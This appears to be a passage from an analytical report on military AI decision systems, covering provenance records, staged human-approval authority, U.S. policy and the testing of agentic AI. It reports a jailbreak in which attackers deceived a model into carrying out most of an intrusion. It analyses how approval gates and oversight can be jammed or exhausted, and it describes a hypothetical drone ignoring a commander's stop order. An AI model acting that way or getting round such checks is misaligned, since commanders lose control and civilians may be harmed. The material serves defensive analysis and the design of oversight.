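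No direct successor to the 2025 guidance appears to be public. In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and agencies from seven other countries revised a separate ASD publication on AI supply chains. NSA took part, but CISA did not sign. The revised text, also available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, adds advice to keep AI inventories and a register of approved model versions. It also explains that hashes and signatures can check data against the published version but can't reveal changes made before publication. It describes methods that would show every change since a dataset's creation as still under development.

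The March guidance also claims that joint reporting in 2025 "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. The 2025 guidance explains how they could do so and what it would cost but identifies no incident, so the claim adds little to the laboratory evidence.

### Where a valid record misleads

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a valid signature ties unaltered metadata to a key but does not certify that the metadata are true. A camera can validly sign a picture of a decoy, and a spoofed receiver that has a key can validly sign its false position. Signatures may make such a deception more convincing, because the report passes every check.

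An attacker with a stolen key can sign anything, and an enemy who captures a drone may obtain a working key without extracting it, as Horshack did with Nikon's. Once the owner discovers the theft, trusted timestamps help separate signatures made before the theft from later ones. This fails if an attacker can replace the timestamps. An enemy could then make genuine pictures appear to have been signed after the theft, so that headquarters discards them.

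If nobody recorded where an old database entry came from, no software can reconstruct its origin. A command that signed its whole target database today could prove only that the entries had not changed since they were signed. The outdated entry for the Minab school, if signed this way, would have carried a valid signature. It would be more honest to mark entries with no recorded origin "origin unknown" until someone checks them.

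Intelligence services cannot always name their sources, but they could give each one a code so that software can tell when two reports share a source. If the code stays the same for years, though, a reader may work out who the source is from the places and dates in the reports. Alternatively, the service could keep the full provenance graph to itself and tell users only whether two reports have a common origin. Without some such method, an ally may receive a report stripped of its history and treat it as confirmation of its own report from the same informant. AI makes sharing harder because NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. One secret intercept could therefore put a whole summary out of reach of the people who need it.

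A language model's citations are a further weak point. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four search engines that used language models to write answers. The citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Those systems are long out of date, and current ones may do better. But signatures cannot solve this problem, because a headquarters can have an authentic summary, an authentic source and a valid link between them even when the source does not support the claim. Somebody still has to compare the claim with the cited passage, and even that will not reveal a document the model left out because of a hidden instruction.

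### What tracking costs

NSA, the G7 group and their partners publish no measurements of how much time, bandwidth or storage tracking takes. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency's page on the G7 list, claims that inventories shorten the response to security breaches, but gives no figures. The sizes of standard signatures allow a rough estimate, which leaves out certificates and computing time.

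A common modern signature takes 64 bytes. NSA and its partners recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and one made with the strongest version of ML-DSA, one such method, takes 4,627 bytes. Even the larger signature adds less than 0.1 per cent to the drone's 5-million-byte image. A ship's AIS position report is 21 bytes long, so the small signature makes it 4 times as long and the large one 221 times. On a slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second, the report takes 0.07 seconds to send without a signature, 0.28 seconds with the small one and 15.5 seconds with the large one.

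Signing reports in batches saves bandwidth but delays verification. If the harbour cell's radar reports once a minute and signs every tenth report, the cell has to wait 9 minutes to verify the first, almost half of its 20-minute window. Another option is a short code computed with a secret that sender and receiver share. Sixteen bytes are enough, but everyone who holds the secret can produce the code, so it does not show which of them sent the report.

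Storage is less of a problem. A video stream of 5 million bits a second takes up 54 gigabytes a day. At 30 images a second, putting a large signature on every image would add 12 gigabytes a day. Hashing every image and signing the hashes together every 10 seconds would add about 0.12 gigabytes a day. The command must also keep whatever it will need to verify the signatures years later, as the Arizona trial showed.

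Checks that need an outside server are the most likely to fail on a weak link. A ship under jamming cannot check whether a certificate is still valid or obtain a new timestamp. It could still use a list of revoked certificates downloaded before sailing, though the list would gradually go out of date. C2PA's rules forbid such lists and allow only online queries, which is one reason a navy could not adopt those rules unchanged. A command must also decide what to do with data it can't verify. If it rejects all such data, an enemy can cut off its supply of usable data by jamming the verification server.

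### What the analyst needs to see

Few analysts will have time to read a provenance graph, so the display has to pick out the parts that could change a decision. For the truck at 11:05, it might show the following:

| Question | Display |
|---|---|
| Where did this come from? | Drone image, radar return, two intelligence reports |
| How old is it? | Image: 2 hours 5 minutes. Recommendation: 10 seconds |
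| Do the reports share a source? | Four reports, three separate origins |
| What did a machine write? | The label and the summary; nobody has checked the label |
| What is missing? | No date for the map entry |

The second row matters because software tends to stamp a product with the time it was made, so the recommendation looks new even though it depends on an image from 09:00. One remedy is to divide each input's age by the time such information usually stays valid. This would work better than giving each product the age of its oldest input, which would nearly always be the terrain map, and that map may be years old and still correct. If a mobile launcher stays put for about 30 minutes, the image's age is about four times its useful life, and the display should show that first.

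The third row addresses the double counting described earlier if the graph is complete. Where it isn't, the display should show "unknown" and not count the report as a separate origin. The fourth row should mark individual sentences, since a single "AI-assisted" label on a whole report doesn't show the reader which claim to check.

Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material has at times exaggerated what C2PA can do, and a display with a green tick beside the word "verified" would invite the same misunderstanding. The label "Unchanged since the drone signed it" is longer but accurate. Even a good display takes some of the analyst's attention, and an operator with seconds to decide may not look at it. A command could therefore also use these records to limit what the system may do without approval, which is part of staged authority.

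## How would staged authority work?

A command that knows where its data came from can use that knowledge to limit what its software does alone. Staged authority is a set of rules for doing this. They let a system do more or less without human approval, depending on four conditions:

- how much harm the action would do if it were a mistake, and whether anyone could undo it
- how far the command trusts the data behind the proposal
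- how much of the decision window is left
- whether the system can reach a commander

The harbour cell's system could turn a camera towards the boat at any time, because a mistake would do no harm. It could call the boat by radio if it had some reason for suspicion, but it could never fire without the watch officer. Few people would object to rules based on harm and trust, but rules based on time and contact are harder to set. A failed radio link is a reason to let the system act alone, because nobody else may be able to act, but also a reason to stop it, because nobody is supervising it.

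### Levels of automation and weapons control orders

Engineers have graded automation since the 1970s. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known scale in 2000. Its ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without human involvement. They applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so one system can be highly automated in analysis and hardly at all in action. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. An enemy who jams the operator's communications can therefore prevent an action at level 5 by blocking the approval, but at level 6 the jamming blocks the veto and the action goes ahead.

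*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, reduces the scale to five levels and attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion between two of them. At the "in the loop" level, a person approves each action. At the "on the loop" level, a person sets limits in advance, watches the machine work within them and can halt it. The paper reserves the "on the loop" level for reversible actions with bounded consequences.

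Air-defence crews have long worked under a simpler scheme, in which a commander gives them one of three weapons control orders. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Each order sets how much evidence the crew needs, and it covers a whole area until the commander changes it. Staged authority would adjust that requirement separately for each target and action, within seconds. But data would then set the level of permission, and an enemy can tamper with data more easily than with a commander's order.

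### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term, and that human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person therefore does not have to approve every shot. The policy also does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

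Parts of the directive already resemble staged authority. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The main exemption from this review covers operator-supervised weapons that target equipment while defending bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks. An automatic gun guarding the harbour against a swarm of unmanned boats would probably qualify. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

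The directive does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapon systems. Decision-support software such as Maven therefore probably falls outside it, even though the software's recommendation may largely determine what the commander does.

A revision of the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, which it must then review every year. In late September, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the new version was not yet public, and none appears to have been published since. The January 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide.

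Opinions differ on how much will change. Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiments and helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the June order. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or human judgement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that there are competing bills in Congress and that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

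The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be a better sign of where policy is heading. Bloomberg reviewed a revision approved in April, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the scale above, humans would move from approving actions to supervising them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply describes current practice and doesn't contradict the forecast.

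### Oktenli's gate outside the model

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the directive sets a requirement without providing a way to meet it. If a machine acts faster than a person can review its actions, the person cannot stop an action before it finishes. He proposes three remedies.

A mechanism outside the AI model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model doesn't control, would decide whether each action is authorised and block those that aren't. Oktenli bases this on an attack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. A model that an attacker can mislead about its task can also be wrong about its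 permissions. The attack was real, but it didn't target a military system.

Before any high-stakes action, the system would also have to wait a limited time for approval and abort if none came. This rule would have forbidden the shot that destroyed the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, if the operator really could not reach his commanders.

Finally, the system's autonomy would depend on the stakes. It could gather more sensor data or reposition itself without asking, but a person would have to authorise a strike that risked irreversible harm. If trust in the inputs dropped, the system would hand the decision to a person. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand over, hold or abort. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) contains a similar but blunter rule, under which no model output can trigger force directly and ambiguous or grave cases automatically go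 to a higher level of review.

An attacker can't use persuasion to get past Oktenli's gate but can still feed it false data. The gate's information about a target usually comes from the same sensors and databases that the model uses. At Minab, a gate that relied on the target database would have accepted the school as a military facility, just as the human reviewers did. A rule that lowered trust in old, unconfirmed entries would have been more likely to catch the error.

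Oktenli also warns that harm can build up from a series of steps that each look permissible, yet tying authority to the stakes of each action doesn't add the steps together. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to do that. Each action *a* gets an irreversibility score *ι*(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the agent must stop for fresh authorisation when

*ι*(*a*₁) + *ι*(*a*₂) + … + *ι*(*a*ₜ) ≥ *I*,

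where *I* is a budget set by the commander. With a budget of 5, the agent has to stop after fifty actions scored 0.1 or five scored 1. The difficulty lies in scoring, since somebody has to judge in advance how irreversible each of an agent's many possible actions would be.

### Writing the commander's intent into the system

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano, who also co-wrote the article on decision advantage discussed earlier, argue that a final approval comes too late. By the time the commander is asked to approve a strike, algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets, which leaves only a narrow set of options. This is a strong objection to relying on Oktenli's hold alone. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intent into the software so that it constrains every step.

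*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites the Australian definition of commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Knowing the intent lets subordinates act without waiting for further orders. Annett and Giordano's version, SYNTHComm, treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, in which slow-changing intent and policy are low frequencies and quick reactions are high ones. A weighting function then strengthens or weakens each part, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. Their article does not show how to turn an order into weights, so for now SYNTHComm is closer to a metaphor than a design.

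SYNTHComm shifts influence from supervisory control to the machine's own response as conditions become more dynamic. This looks risky, because an enemy who sets the tempo can make conditions more dynamic. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. It calls for deeper human involvement when the risk is high and would allow more autonomy when time is short. The harbour boat is both dangerous and urgent, and the paper does not explain which rule should prevail.

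Others would write intent as explicit rules. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" and bases the commander's legal responsibility on the machine fulfilling the commander's intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) turns rules of engagement and intent into clauses that software applies before the system acts, with hardware enforcement for physical systems. These clauses apply at much the same point as Oktenli's gate, so the two approaches could work together. Intent would shape what the model proposes, and a separate check would block whatever breaks the rules.

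Explicit rules lose some of what makes a commander's intent useful among people. A lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed can work out what the commander would want, even if the order never mentioned the bridge. Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles of command by intent with what machines can do, and for several principles their answer was "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role.

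### Authority that runs out

A third group of proposals reduces a system's authority while it is out of contact. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, calls this "authority decay". Before a mission, the responsible people approve and sign a package of rules. The device's privileges then shrink in steps the longer it goes without verification, and the command examines the device's logs afterwards. Campbell includes protection against an attacker who turns back the device's clock to keep old privileges.

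In a fictional exercise in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a search-and-rescue drone performs only the manoeuvres its clauses allow, with or without a radio link. If the commander revokes its mission while the link is down, the order doesn't reach the drone until the link returns, but the drone's authority still expires at limits set in the mission plan. If authority lasts 60 minutes and the commander revokes it after 10, the drone may carry on for another 50. A 5-minute limit would prevent such a long delay, but anyone who could jam the link for 5 minutes could end the mission.

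None of these proposals appears to have had a published field test. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the Pentagon agency DARPA, lists 13 "validated simulations" of his own and says that no fielded system governs autonomous authority proportionally. Campbell estimates that the checks would take about 15 milliseconds on a small processor, give or take 40 per cent, but bases much of this estimate on comparable software.

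| Scheme | What limits the system | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons control orders | A commander's order for an area | Long use by human crews |
| Modern War Institute (Oktenli) | A gate outside the model, a limited hold, the stakes | Argument; simulations reported by the author |
| Annett and Giordano | Intent as constraints and weights, with human checkpoints | Argument |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Enforced clauses; authority that lapses | Fictional exercise |
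| Campbell | Privileges that shrink out of contact | Engineering estimates |
| Sahoo | A budget for irreversible actions; a score for human control | Hypothetical scenario |

### How sure must the harbour cell be?

Staged authority needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be before each action. Let *p* be the probability that the boat is hostile, *L*(wrong) the loss from acting against a harmless boat, and *L*(miss) the loss from failing to act against a hostile one. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*(wrong), and doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*(miss). Acting is better when

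*p* > *L*(wrong) / (*L*(wrong) + *L*(miss)).

If wrongly firing is 9 times as bad as failing to fire, the threshold for firing is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. If a needless radio challenge is one twentieth as bad as a miss, the threshold for a challenge is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The table adds two intermediate steps, and all the ratios are invented. The two estimates come from the three reports about the boat, and are 91 per cent if the reports are independent and 9 per cent if they repeat one source.

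| Action | *L*(wrong) ÷ *L*(miss) | Threshold | Permitted at 91%? | Permitted at 9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio challenge | 1/20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Send a patrol craft | 1/4 | 20% | Yes | No |
| Warning shots | 1 | 50% | Yes | No |
| Fire on the boat | 9 | 90% | Yes | No |

The same three messages therefore permit either an attack on the boat or only a radio call, depending on where they came from. If the provenance record doesn't establish their origin, a cautious system would calculate both figures and allow only what both permit, in this case the radio call. Even above the firing threshold, the system could only request approval to fire, because the watch officer has to approve anything irreversible.

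The challenge also produces new evidence. Suppose the boat doesn't answer, and silence is five times as likely from a hostile crew as from a harmless one. The odds that the boat is hostile rise from 10/99 to 50/99, a probability of about 34 per cent, which permits sending the patrol craft. If the patrol crew then sees a mounted gun, and a gun is twenty times as likely on a hostile boat as on a harmless one, the odds rise to 1000/99. The estimate is 91 per cent again, but it now rests on separate observations. The formula leaves out this benefit because it judges each action by itself. It also overstates the value of the radio call by assuming that every action, if justified, prevents the same loss, when a determined attacker will ignore the call.

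The one-point margin between 91 and 90 per cent matters little. If wrongly firing were 11 times as bad as missing an attack, the threshold would be about 92 per cent and the system could not propose firing at all. But a wrong choice this close to the threshold adds little expected loss. If a missed attack counts as 1 and wrongly firing as 9, then at 91 per cent firing has an expected loss of 0.81 and holding fire 0.91. At 99 per cent the figures are 0.09 and 0.99, so a hold that ends in inaction is much worse than firing.

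Under the latency budget above, the cell has up to 13 minutes for review and authorisation, so a hold of that length would not by itself make the response late. But a hold added to the normal 18-minute procedure could last only 2 minutes.

### Can an enemy freeze the defender?

The main objection to staged authority is that an enemy can create doubt on purpose. An attacker could make the harbour system's sensors disagree or cut its link to the watch officer, and the system would hold while the boat came closer. The attacker would not need to make the boat look harmless. There seems to be no public case of such an attack, so the objection is theoretical, but the attack would require only jamming and spoofing, which are common in war.

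In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, and software scores the quality of human control over them from 0 to 1. An enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones accept it, and one of them keeps watching the false target after the commander tells it to stop. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions for about five minutes. Sahoo presents this as a success because the commander regains control without aborting the mission. But the restriction might also help an enemy who needed five minutes to cross the river.

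The score is also the lowest of six measures, so the attacker can lower it by degrading only one. One measure falls steadily with the time since the last check-in. Assuming it reaches zero after 60 minutes, 48 minutes of jamming would lower the score to 0.2, and any further delay would stop all autonomous action. A single missed check-in restricts a drone to reversible actions.

Signs of tampering are themselves evidence. If the boat's broadcast position is 3 km from its radar echo while every other ship's broadcast matches, the most likely explanations are a faulty transmitter or a deliberately false broadcast. The system should therefore distrust the broadcast and raise its estimate of the probability that the boat is hostile. Jamming across the whole harbour is weaker evidence about this boat, but it still warns the cell that an attack may be coming.

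A command can also approve some defensive actions in advance, so that doubt doesn't stop them. The harbour system could sound the alarm, close a floating barrier and move patrol craft into position while it waits for permission to fire. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes a similar arrangement for computer networks, in which software chooses its response within preset limits and accountability moves from the person on duty to the people who designed those limits. But an enemy can provoke a response it has learned to predict, as the Syrian missile crews found in 1982. Advance approval is therefore safest for actions that do little harm if triggered needlessly. Closing the barrier once by mistake delays a ferry, but an enemy who could make it close ten times a day could blockade the port with little effort.

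Limits on repeated holds address a different attack, in which the attacker triggers one short hold after another. If the cell has 2 minutes of slack, four 30-second holds use all of it, and a fifth makes the response late. A limit on total hold time is better than a limit on each hold, but the system also needs a rule for when the total runs out. If it then fired by default, the attacker could provoke the shot by using up the holds, and if it aborted for good, the attacker could block the defence in the same way. A sensible rule would send the case straight to a named officer, who must make one decision on the evidence available.

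The watch officer may be out of reach, so a deputy can also approve a shot. Suppose jamming cuts off the watch officer 30 per cent of the time. If the deputy's link fails equally often and for unrelated reasons, both are out of reach only 9 per cent of the time. If both use the same radio network, one jammer can cut off both, and the figure stays near 30 per cent. The deputy should therefore be reachable by cable or sit in the same room as the controls. Adding a deputy also gives an intruder a second account to steal. If each account has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2 per cent. Requiring both people to approve would make a false order harder to issue but a freeze easier to cause.

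Together these measures would make a freeze harder to cause and less damaging, but they cannot rule one out. A command that refuses to fire on weak evidence will sometimes hold fire against a real attacker, and an enemy can make that more likely. With the losses assumed here, holding fire on the harbour boat is acceptable at 9 per cent but a serious failure at 99 per cent.

### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

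Oktenli's default of inaction suits decisions in which a wrong action is much worse than a missed one. In some defensive situations, the reverse is true. Suppose an apparent missile is a minute away from a ship, and firing at a false alarm wastes an interceptor worth one fiftieth of the loss from a hit. The threshold for firing is then about a 2 per cent chance that the missile is real, and if it is real, waiting for approval means accepting the hit. The directive's exemption for local defence follows similar reasoning.

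The low threshold for automatic fire no longer applies once friendly aircraft may be nearby. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were also defending against missiles, but they killed allied aircrew by mistake. A commander who wants to authorise automatic fire therefore has to keep friendly and civilian traffic out of the area first.

The same problem arises with satellites, even without any weapon. An article in The Space Review describes a threat approaching a satellite faster than an operator on Earth can see it, get approval and send the command to fire the thrusters. Failing to dodge may destroy the satellite. Dodging a harmless object wastes fuel and may do much more harm, because the article warns that a strategic manoeuvre could set off an international crisis. Advance approval is easier to justify for a short evasive move than for one that brings the satellite close to another country's.

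Machines that are already moving need a safe fallback as well as an instruction to stop. A loitering munition that aborts its attack still has to come down somewhere, and a drone that loses its authority while flying over a city cannot just switch off its engine. The commander has to choose the fallback before launch, such as an empty stretch of sea or a route home, and check that the machine can still find it if jammed.

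The gate should let any properly signed order to stop using force through at once. A gate that holds every high-stakes message for approval may delay the recall of a strike after an analyst has recognised that the target is a school. This exemption would let an enemy with a stolen key call off a genuine attack, but the command could usually order that attack again.

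## How can the defences be tested?

The schemes for staged authority rest on arguments and simulations, so a command that adopts one will have to test it for itself. A model's high accuracy score is weak evidence that the command using it would withstand an attack.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose the harbour cell's vision model mislabels 200 of 10,000 test pictures. For a boat picked at random, the chance of a wrong label is about 2 per cent, but an attacker can choose which boat to send and when. If most of the errors involve low grey hulls at dusk, an attacker who discovers this can send such a boat at that hour, and the chance of a wrong label may be many times higher. An attacker who fails can also change methods and try again. For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency, favours competitions in which people try to break real models and defences. In one such competition,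 people attacked 13 leading models.

The data change too. As described earlier, Maven's first models did far worse in unfamiliar terrain, and a new camera or a new type of decoy could have a similar effect in the harbour.

The result also depends on how many of a system's errors its operators catch. In a hypothetical example, one system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its operators catch only half of its errors because they have come to trust it. A second system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but its more watchful operators catch 90 per cent of its errors. The first produces wrong actions in 1 per cent of cases and the second in 0.5 per cent, so the less accurate system is safer in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises AI red teaming in general for looking mainly for flaws in single models and neglecting how models, users and their surroundings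 affect one another.

### The 2026 review of testing practices

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods can fulfil the promises of rigorous testing made for programmes such as Agent Network. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They identified eight assumptions and argue that all of them hold less well for AI agents.

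| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each | It invents sequences of steps that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to search |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Tools and other agents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference affects every later step |
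| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send one another free text that no specification covers |
| A human operator can control the system | The operator has more to follow and less time to step in |

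In one of their command scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships around a naval task group, which each watch officer passes on to the next. The agent stores its own inferences alongside sensor observations without marking which is which.

An agent with persistent memory could pass a test and still mislead its users. Suppose it starts the test with an empty memory and identifies 95 of 100 ships correctly. In its third week at sea, it guesses from a weak radar echo that a vessel is a trawler. The next officer sees the word "trawler" and cannot tell that it was a guess, and the agent relies on the stored label when it interprets the next echo. The test result was correct, but it does not show that the agent will identify 95 per cent of ships in service, because nobody tested it with three weeks of memory. Current practice does not call for a new test, because the software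 has not changed. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested condition but also remove the continuity that made the agent useful. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system, giving it some of the live inputs that the deployed agent receives, and checking whether the two diverge.

They conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". It could support ten narrower ones if the methods mature:

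- Three concern limits. The agent has a defined role and setting, testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before the agent carries them out.
- Three concern change. Testers can tell a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and get a correction to everything that depends on the faulty information in time.
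- Four concern groups of agents. Testers can measure how the group departs from what its members did alone, observe the messages between them, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

Even the narrower claims are hard to establish. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between identical runs. Richard and colleagues therefore propose giving evidence an expiry date and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

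None of the ten claims fully covers the last row of the table. Richard and colleagues postpone assessing human supervision because it requires experiments on people that their documents did not cover, and because nobody can judge whether operators trust a system too much without first measuring how reliably it behaves. Both reasons are sound, but the gap is large for a command whose main safeguard is a human reviewer. Richard and colleagues also based their review on documents and tested no agents, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps.

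### SABER

Most of the laboratory attacks on sensors described earlier gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, acknowledges that such results may overstate how well the attacks would work in the field. SABER is meant to test this with attackers who start without passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors. They have to break into the system, interfere with its sensors or alter its surroundings, while coping with weather, glare and awkward camera angles.

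The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting a week. In the first exercise, the attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, they try to make autonomous helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The first experiment in each exercise uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the other three use tools developed for the programme.

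DARPA scores the attackers with the formula

ARTE = 1/(*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *θ*s are weights. The attackers should beat their baseline score by 10, 20 and 40 per cent in the three later experiments.

An attack's score can rise without the attack doing more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal, and an attack leaves the vehicle at 80 per cent of its normal speed with *T* and *C* both at 0.5. Halving that speed would raise the score by 29 per cent, and so would cutting *T* and *C* to 0.3 with the speed still at 80 per cent. A cheaper attack is a real threat, but a commander would need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately to tell it from a more damaging one.

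No results from the exercises appear to be public, and it may be too early to expect any. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. If the 24-month schedule began with these awards, the first exercise will run into 2027. DARPA states on its programme page, *SABER*, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

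In an earlier trial, held in late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on American and British robotic vehicles. A Pentagon official described the testing as rigorous, but *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports no measurements.

SABER will leave the command staff largely untested even if DARPA publishes everything. It measures a vehicle's speed and a drone's success, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that language models are out of scope. The exercises could show how often an attack corrupts a drone's view of a truck, but not whether an analyst would notice the error.

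### What American law requires

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, sets deadlines for securing and assessing the Pentagon's AI.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up a team for assessing AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on security rules for acquired AI | 16 June 2026 |
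| 1512 | Report to Congress on how well current practices work | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess every major AI system | 1 January 2028 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the policy to cover threats that include model tampering, hidden instructions and supply-chain attacks, and to set standards for testing and monitoring. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds data poisoning and insider threats, and directs the Pentagon to impose security requirements on contractors while weighing the drawbacks of slowing development. Neither section names false sensor readings, deliberate delay or operator overload, but both lists are open-ended, so the Pentagon could add them.

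AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the assessment framework to include performance standards, testing procedures and time periods for validating models. It doesn't require tests with operators, and it makes assessments compulsory only for "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a harbour-defence system with 150 users would not, even if it proposed the use of weapons.

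Four of the six deadlines have passed. The August report and the progress updates go to congressional committees, and the law does not require them to be published, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the Pentagon complied. Lawfare warned that the Pentagon might carry out the assessment framework with less attention to safety than the wording suggests, but found that Congress and the Pentagon broadly agreed on the need for AI cybersecurity.

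### A combined exercise

None of these tests puts a command staff under all three kinds of pressure at once. An exercise using the harbour cell could do this. Each crew would work on a copy of its usual system with no connection to live weapons or other headquarters, so that no false report could reach either.

The exercise directors could feed in false data, such as a broadcast position 3 km from the radar echo or three copies of one anonymous post. They could also delay messages by 90 seconds and raise the number of alerts from 48 to 54 an hour. Each of these three pressures could be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The combination with all three off is essential because crews make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. Some boats would be hostile and others harmless. The crews would face the combinations in random order, without knowing which one was in use.

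The directors would test the defences by running all eight combinations with and without the provenance display and staged authority. If crews with the display fire on fewer harmless boats but let more hostile ones through, the command can decide whether to accept that trade-off.

| Measure | How to record it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Share of harmless boats that the crew acts against | A crew that never acts scores perfectly |
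| Missed actions | Share of hostile boats that the crew ignores or stops too late | A crew that fires at everything scores well |
| Time to decision | Minutes from first detection to the order | A fast decision may be wrong |
| Time to detect the deception | Minutes from the first false report to the crew's first challenge to it | Leaving out crews that never notice |
| Recovery | Minutes from the withdrawal of a source until the crew has rechecked everything that relied on it | Discarding good reports along with the bad |

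For the fourth measure, the directors should report what share of crews had noticed the deception by each minute, rather than the average time to notice. If four crews out of ten notice after 3 minutes and the other six never do, the average among those that noticed is 3 minutes, which looks excellent even though most crews never noticed.

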